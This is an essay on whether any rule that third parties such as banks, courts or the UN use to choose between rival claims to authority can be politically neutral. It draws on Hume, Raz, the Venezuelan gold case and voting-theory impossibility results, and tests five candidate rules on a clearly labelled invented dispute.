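# Can any rule for choosing between rival claims to authority be politically neutral?

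## Rival claims to authority and the need for a rule

An authority claim is a claim to be entitled to rule a place, hold an office or dispose of a public asset. Governments make such claims, as do governments in exile, peoples without a state and the boards of central banks. Most go undisputed. When two or more parties claim the same authority, each becomes a claimant, and the dispute soon reaches third parties whose ordinary business depends on who holds that authority. A bank needs to know whose signature releases a deposit, and a mapmaker has to decide where to draw the border. Courts, airlines, museums and the makers of software that lists countries face the same problem. Third parties claim nothing for themselves, but their conduct affects which claimant prevails.

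Claimants argue about title, the ground on which one of them is supposed to be entitled, such as a treaty, an election or long residence. The claimant that currently holds what is in dispute is the possessor, whether or not it is entitled to it, and a government in exile can have an excellent title without holding any territory. A third party that would rather not judge each dispute on its merits can adopt a tie-breaking rule, a general rule for deciding which claimant to treat as entitled. A bank or a court could then apply the rule without taking sides, but only if the rule is itself politically neutral, and it's not obvious that any rule is.

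### Territory, government and assets

Disputes over authority come in three kinds, which tend to spill into one another.

In a territorial dispute, the claimants disagree about where one party's authority ends and another's begins. Both states usually survive, whichever wins. Russia and Ukraine have had such a dispute over Crimea since Russia annexed it in 2014.

Two bodies can each claim to be the government of the same state without disputing its borders, and at most one of them can be right. Myanmar's military-backed government and its opponents make rival claims of this kind. In September 2026 the government said that Myanmar's ambassador to the United Nations, who is loyal to the ousted leader Aung San Suu Kyi, was occupying the office illegitimately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026).

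The third kind concerns a public asset, and the claimants may agree about who owns it. The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) dealt with gold worth about $1.95 billion that the Bank of England held for Venezuela's central bank. Both sides accepted that the central bank owned the gold. But Nicolás Maduro, as president, and Juan Guaidó, as interim president, had each appointed a board, and the two sides disputed which board could give instructions on the central bank's behalf. A similar dispute arose over archaeological objects that four Crimean museums had lent to an Amsterdam museum, when both the Crimean museums and the Ukrainian state demanded them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Allard Pierson Museum has to hand over the Crimean Treasures*, could not establish who owned three of the four collections, but held that this didn't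 matter because the question before it was to whom the museum should hand over the objects.

These differences affect the choice of a rule. Asking the inhabitants which state they prefer is a natural way to resolve a dispute over a province, but much less so for a dispute over gold held in London.

### Why third parties end up choosing

A third party can sometimes stay out of a dispute over authority. In 2014, Russia announced that it would provide air traffic control in the Crimean airspace for which Ukraine was responsible. The European Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Simferopol Flight Information Region (FIR)* (2014) warned that two services might be controlling flights in the same airspace and recommended that airlines avoid it. Airlines could take a detour without deciding which country had authority there.

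An assembly cannot avoid a dispute over a seat in this way. In December 2026 the UN General Assembly kept Myanmar's ambassador in place, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). Keeping him favoured one claimant, seating the military-backed government's choice would have favoured the other, and leaving the seat empty would have silenced both.

The Bank of England had received conflicting instructions from the two Venezuelan boards. It couldn't avoid the dispute by doing nothing, since the Maduro Board sued it for breach of contract for not accepting that board's instructions. The Bank asked the court whose instructions it should follow, and the court looked to the British government. Under what the UK Supreme Court calls the "one voice principle", courts accept as conclusive the executive's statement of whom it recognises as a foreign head of state, and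 the Foreign Secretary had already recognised Guaidó in February 2019. The Bank and the court each had a respectable reason to defer, but they still left the question to a government that had taken a side.

Even then the gold stayed where it was, because the validity of several Venezuelan court judgments was still undecided. In December 2026 the Venezuelan government and part of the opposition said they had agreed that the board in Caracas alone could dispose of the gold, and that the British court had been formally notified, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga* (2026). Third parties can't count on rival claimants agreeing, and this agreement came more than six years after the two boards first gave conflicting instructions.

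### Hume's five titles

The philosophical problem is much older than central banks' gold accounts. The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered it from the position of a subject in *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Even if people ought ordinarily to obey the government, they still need to know which government to obey, and the usefulness of government in general does not settle that. *Time, Revolution, and Prescriptive Right in Hume's Theory of Government* (1995) treats this question as separate from the better-known part of Hume's theory, which explains why people should have a government and obey it at all.

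Hume argues that people need a general rule for choosing between rival claimants because they would disagree about who would govern best. Private interests differ from person to person, and although the public interest is a single thing, people hold different opinions about what it requires. If they chose rulers by interest, they would disagree about the ruler too, and government exists largely to prevent that sort of disorder. The interest that leads people to accept a government therefore requires them to stop consulting interest when they identify their rulers. Hume compares this with property. Everyone gains from stable possession, but reassigning each field to whoever could make best use of it would not produce stability. In both cases people need general rules, even if the grounds for those rules look frivolous compared with the importance of having them.

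When a state is founded, a promise might determine who rules. Hume thinks that once the government has lasted for some time, the right to rule depends instead on five other titles to authority.

The first is long possession. Hume observes that almost every government began in usurpation or rebellion, and that only time makes its authority seem just. A century is scarcely enough for a new government, though a person soon feels entitled to a horse or a suit of clothes. Where no form of government has lasted that long, present possession gives the ruler a title, chiefly because displacing a ruler means bloodshed. Conquest, the third title, resembles present possession but has somewhat more force. Hume thinks this is because people admire conquerors and detest usurpers, so they more readily see a right in one sovereign's victory over another than in a subject's successful revolt.

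Succession comes fourth, and applies when the founder of a monarchy dies and none of the first three titles settles the matter. (An established hereditary monarchy falls under long possession, since custom has already fixed its rule.) Hume says a nation needs the succession fixed in some way, but any way would serve its interest equally well. People favour the son partly from a habit of the imagination, which already connects him with his father's authority. The same habit can support a rival, such as the younger Cyrus, who claimed the Persian throne over his elder brother Artaxerxes because he was born after their father became king and so was, in a sense, the first son of a king. Hume does not endorse this argument, but thinks nobody would have tried it unless it had some appeal.

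The last title is positive law, where a legislature sets the form of government and the line of succession. A legislature can only get its authority from one of the other titles, and Hume thinks the laws it makes have less force than the title behind them. If an ancient legislature suddenly replaced the whole constitution, few subjects would feel bound by the new one unless it plainly served the public good.

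### When the titles conflict

These titles are manageable while they agree. For Hume, a government has the strongest title when it has long possession, present possession, succession, positive law and an original contract behind it. (He drops conquest from this list and brings back the original contract without explaining why.) But when the titles are "mingled and oppos'd in different degrees", Hume says the swords of soldiers are more likely to resolve the matter than the arguments of lawyers and philosophers.

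G. J. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, takes this to mean that brute force determines legitimacy in such cases. That seems stronger than what Hume wrote. Force can end a dispute without showing who was right, and Hume accepts the right of the stronger where no other title opposes it. In a footnote he adds that present possession and conquest cannot by themselves defeat long possession and positive law. They can decide between otherwise equal titles, and sometimes even make the weaker one prevail, but he says how much weight they have is "difficult to determine". So Hume lists the considerations without their weights, which a third party would need to decide a mixed case.

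His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who had a son by birth, Drusus, and a son by adoption, Germanicus. Suppose Tiberius had died while both were alive without naming either as heir. If blood outranks adoption, Drusus inherits the empire. But Roman families treated adopted sons as equal to natural ones, and adoption had already decided the imperial succession twice. If the two are equal, perhaps the elder should rule. Germanicus was born first, but Tiberius adopted him after Drusus was born, so either could count as the elder. It is also unclear why age should matter, since the eldest son had no advantage in private Roman families. And perhaps two precedents were too few to make the empire hereditary at all, in which case it might belong to the stronger man or to whoever already held it.

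More facts about the two men would not have helped, because everyone could agree on the birthdays and the date of the adoption and still disagree about which of these facts confers a right to rule. To settle that, they would need a further rule for ranking the rules, and Drusus's supporters and Germanicus's supporters would probably distrust each other's ranking. Hume concludes that no answer to such questions will satisfy an enquirer "who adopts no party" and accepts only sound reason and philosophy.

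Hume also notes that rulers often seem to acquire a right from their successors. People regard Julius Caesar as the first Roman emperor because his form of government lasted, but they treat Sulla and Marius as usurpers, though their titles were really no different. This may well describe how later generations think, but it can't help a bank that needs an answer this week. If the bank's decision helps determine which claimant lasts, the bank would also be influencing the outcome it was supposed to judge by.

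Hume thinks argument cannot settle the mixed cases, but he does not say that every claimant is as good as any other. In his view, controversies about the rights of princes should give way to the interests of peace and liberty. That is sensible advice, though a state that has just lost a province may not see an appeal to peace as impartial. Hume is also explaining how subjects come to feel bound to a ruler through custom and the association of ideas. A third party such as the Bank of England, which had no habit of obeying either Venezuelan president, needs reasons that apply to outsiders.

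### Five rules a third party might use

The main candidates today are these:

- Majority recognition at the United Nations: treat as entitled the claimant that most member states recognise, recognition being a state's or organisation's formal acceptance of a claimant as a state or government.
- Effective control: treat as entitled the claimant that actually governs the place, with a fair degree of stability.
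- Consent of the inhabitants: treat as entitled the claimant that the people of the place prefer.
- First in time: treat as entitled the claimant that was there earliest.
- Refusing to act, or abstention: do nothing for or against any claimant, if necessary by taking the disputed thing into custody, which means holding it for whoever later proves entitled so that no claimant can use it meanwhile.

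Some of these rules have parallels in Hume. Effective control is close to present possession, and consent resembles the promise he set aside. First in time resembles long possession but can favor a different party, since the party that arrived first may not have ruled longest. Recognition by other states and abstention have no counterpart on his list. The absence of abstention is unsurprising, because a subject has to live under some government and an outsider often doesn't.

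### An invented dispute

The following case and its numbers are invented so that all five rules can be tried on the same facts.

State A governed a territory from 1920 until State B seized it twelve years ago. B governs it now. People C lived there before either state arrived. All three claim the territory. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 110 recognise A's title, 15 recognise B's, and 68 take no position.

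The territory has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 750,000 are long-standing and 250,000 arrived after the seizure. Another 400,000 people are displaced and live elsewhere. Their preferences divide like this:

| Group | Number | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-standing residents | 750,000 | 430,000 | 320,000 |
| Residents who arrived after the seizure | 250,000 | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| Displaced people | 400,000 | 380,000 | 20,000 |

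These figures cover only the choice between A and B. They don't show how many people in each group belong to People C, or how many would have chosen C if they could.

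## What "politically neutral" can mean

Suppose a bank treated State A as entitled because a majority of UN members recognise its title. The bank could fairly call itself neutral, because it would have applied the same rule if the majority had recognised State B's title instead. State B could also fairly say that the bank was not neutral, because it had helped State B's rival. These claims don't contradict each other, because the bank and State B mean different things by "neutral".

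Liberal philosophers have argued about neutrality for decades, though usually about a different problem: whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", meaning their views about what makes a life worth living. Most of their distinctions carry over to rival claims to authority. At least four senses of the word matter here:

- **Neutrality of effect:** the third party helps or hinders every claimant to an equal degree.
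- **Neutrality of treatment:** the third party applies the same test to every claimant, whoever then wins.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the rule rests on reasons that do not presuppose that one side is right.
- **Neutrality by acceptance:** all the claimants have agreed to the rule.

(Theorists of voting also give the name "neutrality" to a formal axiom, which is narrower than any of these.)

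### Telling the four apart

Suppose a tribunal requires two claimants to prove title with original documents, and one claimant's archive burned down a century ago. The tribunal applies the same test to both, so it has neutrality of treatment. But the test is much harder for one claimant to meet, so it lacks neutrality of effect. The tribunal could instead accept sworn testimony from the claimant without an archive and still require documents from the other. If that made the rules of evidence equally hard for both to meet, the tribunal would have gained neutrality of effect by giving up neutrality of treatment.

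A rule can also treat claimants alike and still rest on a reason that takes sides. "Treat as entitled whichever claimant the old treaty names" applies the same test to everyone. But if one claimant's whole case is that it was forced at gunpoint to sign the treaty, choosing the treaty as the test presupposes that this claimant is wrong. Almost any preference can be turned into a general test in this way, so neutrality of treatment means little unless there is independent support for the choice of test.

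Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), describes the reverse case. Legislators give one church official status without knowing whether its teaching is true, because they expect that associating the state with the majority's religion will make many citizens see the state as more legitimate. Their reason doesn't presuppose that any religion is right, but they still give one church a privilege that the others lack. Hume justifies present possession in a similar way. He wanted to avoid bloodshed, which is not a reason to think the possessor has the better title, but his rule always favors the possessor.

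The Venezuelan agreement about the gold comes close to neutrality by acceptance, although only part of the opposition joined it. If the whole opposition had agreed, the Bank of England could have followed the agreement without imposing a rule on anyone, but one board would still have received everything. How the claimants came to agree also matters, because a claimant that is losing a war may accept a rule it thinks is unjust.

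### Equal help and equal results

Patten thinks the usual ways of defining neutrality face a dilemma. If neutrality depends on the reasons for a policy, an official church can count as neutral, which looks plainly wrong. If it depends on effects, almost nothing counts as neutral. Basic liberties make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than they would be in a society that locked people into them, and a fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the liberal philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", because educational institutions inevitably influence which views flourish.

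Patten's solution is to compare how the state treats each way of life rather than how each fares as a result. A philanthropist with two worthy projects could give both the same sum, or could divide the money to make their success as equal as possible, which usually means giving them different sums. Or suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport there. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to form a team. The town has still treated both groups neutrally because it gave them the same permission, even though only the softball players get a game. By contrast, taxing the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25% is unequal treatment, even if the difference doesn't change how many people follow each.

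He describes three ways for a state to treat rivals equally. It can set general rules and otherwise stay out, as when it lets people buy what they want in a market. It can provide something that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service that protects synagogues along with every other building. Or it can give each group its own comparable benefit, as when a town with a skateboard park also tries to provide a swimming pool and squash courts.

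This works well where the state has many similar things to give. A third party to a dispute over authority often has only one, such as a seat in an assembly or control of an account. It can't divide that equally among the claimants, and it may have nothing comparable to offer the loser. For tie-breaking rules, neutrality of treatment therefore has to mean holding every claimant to the same test. Ferdman, in *From Inevitable Establishment to Mutual Exclusion*, discusses a similar difficulty inside a state, where choosing an official language means establishing one and excluding others. Some liberals would justify the choice by universal reasons, without claiming that the chosen language is better. Ferdman argues that this doesn't work for everything the state must establish.

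### Why acting neutrally can be unfair

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used a stricter notion of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes him at length and defends this notion. Raz's "principled neutrality" requires that a person be able to affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder them equally, and do so for reasons that "essentially depend" on the action's equal effect. "By-product neutrality" drops the condition about reasons. Suppose a bank's computer system freezes two rival claimants' accounts, costing each the same amount. The bank's neutrality is principled if it froze the accounts because the costs would be equal, but only a by-product if the freeze was a computer fault.

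A rule has no reasons, so principled neutrality can only belong to the people who adopt or apply it, which makes it hard to check from outside. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent and that an action's consequences are also uncertain. A claimant can at least inspect a published rule, so judging rules by their tests and stated justifications has a practical advantage.

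Raz's notion fits disputes over authority rather well. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, whom Iwasa also quotes, observes that Raz defines neutrality only for contests in which one party's loss is another's gain. A dispute over authority is such a contest, because two boards can't both have the final say over the same gold. Pursuing different ideas of a good life often isn't, since both people can succeed.

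Raz borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore to separate neutrality from fairness. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. He knows that the older child, who is stronger and more resourceful, will win if he stays out of it, helps both equally, or hinders both equally. Montefiore remarks that this may seem an odd form of neutrality to the weaker child. If their strengths are 7 and 4, two units of help for each make them 9 and 6, and two units of hindrance make them 5 and 2, so the gap remains three. The father can close it only by giving the younger child three units more than the older one, and then he isn't neutral.

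Raz concludes that acting neutrally and acting fairly are different. Neutrality may be a means to a fair contest when the parties are well matched. But when they are badly matched, neutrality can be unfair, and Raz thinks there may not be even a prima facie reason to be neutral.

The distinction seems right to me in one respect that matters here.

Equal help does not correct an unequal contest, but correcting it would not necessarily be fair. If the older child owns the toy the children are fighting over, a more even fight gives the younger one a better chance of taking it. To act fairly, the father has to find out whose toy it is. Similarly, a third party faced with rival claims to authority has to judge whose claim is rightful, and a tie-breaking rule was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

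### The baseline argument

So far "helping" and "hindering" have seemed clear enough. But an act helps or hinders someone only in comparison with a baseline, the state of affairs against which one measures the difference it makes. Raz's argument about baselines, as Iwasa presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. To be neutral is to help or hinder each party to an equal degree.
2. Whether an act helps or hinders a party depends on the baseline.
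3. There are always different baselines, and they give conflicting verdicts on the same act.
4. There are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others.
5. So there are no rational grounds for calling the act neutral rather than partial.

Raz's example is Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no commercial or other relations with either country, though it might have been able to establish them. Suppose it could have supplied both sides with something useful that Somalia was short of and Ethiopia was not. If the baseline is what Uruguay was already doing, sending nothing leaves both sides where they were, and starting to supply Somalia helps one of them. If the baseline is what Uruguay could have done, sending nothing deprives Somalia of more than it deprives Ethiopia, so Uruguay would have to start trading to be neutral. Raz notes that the common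 understanding of neutrality fits the first baseline. Most people would think Uruguay had broken its neutrality if it began sending militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting started.

The problem is worse when the parties disagree about the past. In the invented dispute between State A and State B, suppose a shipping company pays port fees of $10 million a year. A received them until the seizure, B receives them now, and before 1920 neither state did. The company can pay B, pay A, or pay neither. The table gives the resulting gain or loss for each state, in millions of dollars a year:

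| Policy | Baseline: today | Baseline: just before the seizure | Baseline: before 1920 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay B | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B +10 | A 0, B +10 |
| Pay A | A +10, B −10 | A 0, B 0 | A +10, B 0 |
| Pay neither | A 0, B −10 | A −10, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

Each policy has a neutral effect between A and B relative to exactly one baseline. B will prefer today's baseline, A will prefer the one before the seizure, and People C might well choose the one before 1920. The argument that abstention favours the possessor also needs a baseline, because it depends on what the possessor would have had otherwise.

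The weakest premise is that there are no rational grounds for choosing between baselines. A shipping company could have a good reason to start from today's payments, such as keeping its conduct predictable, and this reason doesn't presuppose that B has the better title. A would reply that the seizure was wrongful and that nobody should measure anything from its results. That is also a reason, but it depends on A's title. So the argument shows that nobody can establish neutrality of effect just by counting gains and losses without first defending a baseline, but it doesn't show that every choice of baseline is arbitrary.

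It also doesn't show that neutrality is an illusion. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but that doesn't make speed an illusion. Once the company has fixed a baseline, it can be more or less neutral. From today's baseline, withholding $1 million from B is a smaller departure than withholding all $10 million. Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", a remark that Fisher and colleagues use to defend approximate neutrality in chatbots. The remark is hard to reconcile with Iwasa's reading, on which Raz denies that a state can even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. But knowing that neutrality comes in degrees doesn't help anyone choose the baseline.

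### Can the parties' expectations supply the baseline?

In a 1990 reply to Raz, Wojciech Sadurski denied that Uruguay hinders Somalia by sending nothing. He argued that countries go to war with rational expectations about their military resources, including what allies and suppliers will provide, and that Somalia had no reason to count on Uruguay. The right baseline, in his view, is what the warring parties could rationally expect of the third party, so Uruguay stays neutral by doing what both sides expected.

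Iwasa answers that people in the same circumstances can rationally expect different things because they start from different assumptions. Appealing to expectations therefore doesn't necessarily settle which action is neutral.

Sadurski seems right about Uruguay. Two countries with no links to it would hardly have formed conflicting expectations about its supplies, and Iwasa's answer shows only that expectations sometimes fail to settle the matter. But they fail in the sort of case that troubles third parties. The Bank of England, for example, couldn't satisfy both Venezuelan boards. The Maduro Board could reasonably have expected it to keep obeying the authorities in control in Caracas, and the Guaidó Board could just as reasonably have expected it to follow the British government's recognition of Guaidó.

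Expectations also depend on what third parties have done before. A country that had always armed only Ethiopia could keep doing so and meet everyone's expectations, but it would not be neutral. If a bank announces that it will obey whichever claimant controls the capital, both claimants will soon expect that. The bank would then be neutral by Sadurski's standard, but so would a bank that had announced the opposite rule. Expectations give third parties a good reason to be consistent, but are much less useful for deciding which rule they should adopt.

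### Stopping the weapons and selling the food

Raz calls neutrality "comprehensive" when a third party helps or hinders the parties to a conflict equally in everything relevant to it, and "narrow" when it does so only in activities and resources that they wouldn't want if there were no conflict. Suppose a country has been selling weapons and food to one side in a war. If it stops selling weapons but continues to sell food, it can be narrowly neutral, because people would need food even without a war. It isn't comprehensively neutral, because the food also helps that side keep fighting.

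Raz doubted that narrow neutrality is enough for a state dealing with conceptions of the good, because pursuing them involves the whole of life. Sadurski thought that a state could separate out the resources that matter to a particular disagreement. For example, if a militantly atheist state prevents someone from becoming a priest, better sports facilities or more foreign travel won't satisfy him, so the state could concentrate on the resources his ambition requires. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest isn't neutral towards people who want a communal life without religion. This objection has some force, because narrowing the range of relevant resources doesn't make neutrality of effect possible if the parties want incompatible things within that range.

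The distinction between weapons and food works for two states at war over something other than the right to govern, but much less well for rival claimants to authority. A government would collect taxes, register births and issue land deeds even if it had no rival, so these activities pass Raz's test for things outside the conflict. A third party could therefore accept the possessor's land deeds and remain narrowly neutral, even though the right to issue those deeds is part of what the claimants are disputing.

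Iwasa also argues that neutrality becomes almost impossible as the number of parties grows. Suppose A wants −4 of some good and B wants 6. A state that supplies 1 is five away from both. If C arrives and wants 1, supplying 1 gives C everything it wants, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state can make the distances proportionally closer by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000, which is 1,004 from what A wants, 994 from what B wants and 999 from what C wants.

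The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns equal distance from what people want, which is a form of neutrality of effect. A state that always supplied the average would still supply 1 after C arrived, and C would do best because its preference happens to match the average. The rule might be unfair, but it has neutrality of treatment because the state applies it to everyone.

### Can neutrality have a neutral justification?

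Neutrality of justification avoids the trouble with measuring effects, but it can be too easy to achieve. Grill (2012), in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning*, discusses George Sher's attempts to define it. Sher noticed that some possible argument with neutral premises exists for any policy. A supporter of State B can cite stability, for example, and a supporter of State A can cite deterring invasions. Sher therefore also required that the argument contain no implausible premises or obvious fallacies, and that it justify the policy reasonably strongly. Grill objects that Sher lets policymakers judge this for themselves, so a policy could count as neutral because of an honest mistake. He would rather treat neutrality as a filter that removes non-neutral reasons before the reasoning begins. A third party would then set aside any premise about which claimant has title and see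 which rule the remaining reasons support.

Michael Perry, in *Neutral Politics?* (1989), argues that whether to be neutral is itself contested. On some views of what is good for people, a government should stay neutral in a given controversy, and on others it should take a side. Anyone who argues for staying neutral has to affirm one of the views that favour neutrality over those that don't, so no justification of neutrality can be neutral between all views. Perry notes that Bruce Ackerman, a prominent defender of neutral politics, accepts this.

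The objection applies to banks and airlines too. Suppose a claimant believes that God promised it the territory and that every decent outsider must help it. A third party that stays out of the dispute has rejected the belief that it must help.

Larmore's (1999) *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* gives a liberal reply that concedes much of this. He thinks political principles should be independent of disputed views about the good life but can't be independent of morality, because they rest on respect for persons. People can think and act on reasons, and a state that secures their obedience by force alone uses them merely as means. To respect them, it must be able to justify its coercive principles to them as well as to itself. This respect leads liberals to look for common ground, so it has to come first, and Larmore does not claim that it matters because everyone already shares it.

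According to Rawls's similar "liberal principle of legitimacy", political power is fully proper only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Larmore emphasises that this agreement is idealised. It depends on what people would accept if they were reasonable and committed to equal respect, which may differ from what they do accept. A third party that relies on it therefore offers neutrality of justification, but can't claim neutrality by acceptance if one of the claimants still objects.

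Perry and Larmore agree that neutrality rests on values that some people reject. The remaining disagreement is about how much that matters. For a third party choosing a tie-breaking rule, it often matters little. Patten imagines the United States staying neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. That friendship is not a neutral value, but it doesn't favour Denmark over Norway. Koppelman (2014), in *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality*, finds the same pattern in American law, where the state stays neutral between religions partly because it regards religion in general as valuable. He also lists more modest grounds for neutrality, including civil peace and the state's incompetence to settle certain questions. A bank could use the argument from incompetence without offending either claimant, since bankers have no special skill in judging title.

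The reply is weaker when the claimants disagree about the very value that supports the rule. A claimant who benefits from the status quo will accept peace as a reason more readily than one who would have to fight to regain its province. A claimant who argues that the inhabitants' wishes are irrelevant won't see respect for those wishes as neutral. The same reason can therefore be neutral between Denmark and Norway but partisan between State B and People C. Calling a rule "neutral" is not much use without saying in which sense, between whom, and from what baseline.

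## Equal claims: why a fixed rule must favour someone

Suppose two claimants have equally good claims to the same office, and a third party applies a rule that always names one winner. The rule has to respond to some difference between them. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, explains the problem using school places. If a school chooses between two children with supposedly equal claims because of some difference between them, that difference may affect the strength of their claims, in which case the claims weren't equal. Otherwise, the school has favoured one child for an irrelevant reason.

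If two claims to authority are alike in every relevant respect, a tie-breaking rule that always names one winner has to rely on something irrelevant. If the claims differ, someone has to decide which differences count, and the claimants will probably disagree about that too.

### Two judges who disagree

Voting theorists have proved a precise version of the point about equal claims. Imagine that two judges must choose between State A and State B, and that the first judge votes for A and the second for B. A rule for turning their votes into a decision might reasonably meet three conditions:

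- **Anonymity:** the result doesn't depend on which judge cast which vote.
- **Neutrality:** the result doesn't depend on the claimants' names. If every vote for A became a vote for B and every vote for B became a vote for A, the winner would switch as well.
- **Resoluteness:** the rule always names exactly one winner.

Neutrality here is the voting theorists' formal axiom, a narrow form of neutrality of treatment.

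No rule for two judges and two claimants meets all three conditions. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives a proof that works by swapping names:

1. Suppose the rule names A as the winner. (The argument is the same if it names B.)
2. Swap the claimants' names on both votes, so that the first judge votes for B and the second for A. By neutrality, the winner must now be B.
3. There is still one vote for each claimant, and only the judges have changed places. By anonymity, the winner must still be A.
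4. A resolute rule can't name both, so no rule meets all three conditions.

A court can avoid this problem by giving up any one of these requirements. It can declare a tie, which leaves the bank or airline without an answer. Or it can give up neutrality by letting the status quo survive a tied vote, a common arrangement that appears in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025). In a dispute over who should hold something, the possessor then keeps it.

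The court can instead give up anonymity and let the senior judge decide. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) shows that if there are only two judges, the rule is neutral and resolute, and an extra vote never harms the option that receives it, then one of the judges decides every case.

Perhaps neutrality is too strict a requirement. Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, propose the weaker condition that each option win in the same number of possible combinations of votes. Many larger elections can meet this condition where they could not meet neutrality, but it helps little with the two judges. They can vote in four ways: both for A, both for B, or one for each in either order. Anonymity requires the same winner in both split cases, say A. Each claimant must win twice, so B has to win the other two cases,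 including the one where both judges voted for A.

### Larger panels and abstentions

A third judge would prevent ties between two claimants, so it might seem that the problem only affects panels with an even number of members. The economist Hervé Moulin found the exact condition. As Ozkes and Sanver state it, a rule with all three properties exists for *n* voters and *m* options if and only if *m* cannot be written as a sum of divisors of *n* greater than 1. (The sum can have a single term, or use the same divisor twice, and each voter ranks all the options without ties.)

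A suitable rule exists for 193 voters and two options. Since 193 is prime, its only divisor greater than 1 is 193 itself, and no sum of 193s equals 2. Ordinary majority rule is one such rule.

Now take 15 voters and three options. The divisors of 15 greater than 1 are 3, 5 and 15, and 3 is already one of them, so no suitable rule exists. To see why, suppose the votes are:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
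|---:|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

Ten of the fifteen voters prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and ten prefer C to A. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the table still contains the same three rankings with five voters each, so anonymity requires the same winner as before. But neutrality requires the winner's name to change, whichever option won.

Divisors matter because, if the options can be split into groups whose sizes all divide the number of voters, some set of votes stays the same when the names rotate within each group. If every group has at least two members, those votes give no basis for choosing any option over the others in its group.

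With 15 voters and four options, a rule exists again, because no sum of 3s, 5s and 15s equals 4. But suppose all 15 voters rank the fourth option, D, last, and divide over the other three as in the table. Rotating A, B and C leaves the votes unchanged, so none of them can win and the rule has to choose D. To rule out results like this, Moulin's condition must be stricter and require that the number of voters have no prime divisor less than or equal to the number of options. Fifteen is divisible by 3, so it fails with four options as well as with three.

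Abstentions make ties possible again even when the full membership is odd. If one of the 193 abstains, the rest can divide 96 to 96, and swapping the claimants' names leaves the totals unchanged. In the invented dispute, 68 states took no position on the territory, which left an odd number, 125, that did. One more abstention would have left 124, who could divide 62 to 62. According to *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022), no voting method is anonymous, neutral and resolute once the set of voters can vary, even for two candidates. Changing how the votes are counted doesn't help much. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, set out May's theorem, which shows that with two options majority rule is the only anonymous and neutral rule under which one voter's change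 of mind always breaks a tie. When the votes are level, majority rule returns both options.

Dhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by replacing anonymity with the weaker requirement that every voter have equal influence. On one standard measure, a voter's influence is the chance that they turn a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join it in random order. With two or more voters, a resolute rule that gives them all equal influence in this sense exists unless the number of voters is a power of 2. 192 is not a power of 2, so such a rule exists even after the abstention.

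Such rules can still produce surprising results. In one of their examples, nine voters form three groups of three, each group takes a majority vote, and the option that carries two groups wins. Every voter has the same role, but an option can win with four votes to five by carrying two groups 2 to 1 and losing the third 3 to 0. The losing option could have won if its five votes had come from different people. A claimant that lost a province this way would want to know who drew up the groups, because the grouping can decide the result.

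### When the claims differ

Real claimants are rarely alike in every respect, but a rule that must rank them all strictly cannot treat them alike if there is even one possible case in which the record doesn't distinguish two of them. This result, from *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026), generalises the impossibility result beyond voting. Feys uses the phrase "honest until forced to be arbitrary" for systems like those of football leagues, which first compare goal difference, then goals scored, the matches between the tied teams and their disciplinary records, and finally draw lots.

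A fact can distinguish two claimants, as the alphabetical order of their names does, without being a good reason to prefer one of them. No two governments have the same history, so a third party that consulted a longer record could nearly always find a difference, but that difference may not justify a choice. A league can use goal difference to separate tied clubs because the clubs knew the rules before the season started. State A and State B have no such rules, and each will propose the difference that favours it.

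The impossibility result also applies here in a less obvious way, if the titles take the place of the judges. In the invented dispute, A has far more recognition than B, and People C has none. People C was there first, followed by A and then B. B controls the territory, and suppose that C runs a few village councils while A runs nothing. Then the three titles rank the claimants as follows:

| Title | First | Second | Third |
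|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A | B | C |
| Effective control | B | C | A |
| First in time | C | A | B |

This is the same pattern as with the 15 voters. If a bank gives the three titles equal weight, considers only these rankings and treats the claimants alike, it can't name a winner. To choose one, it has to decide that some titles matter more than others, and Hume left that kind of weighting out of his list.

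The bank could also consider the size of each claimant's lead, since A leads in recognition by 110 states to 15. This would probably break the symmetry, but the bank would then need to know how many recognising states are worth a year of effective control, and it can't work that out from the number of states or years.

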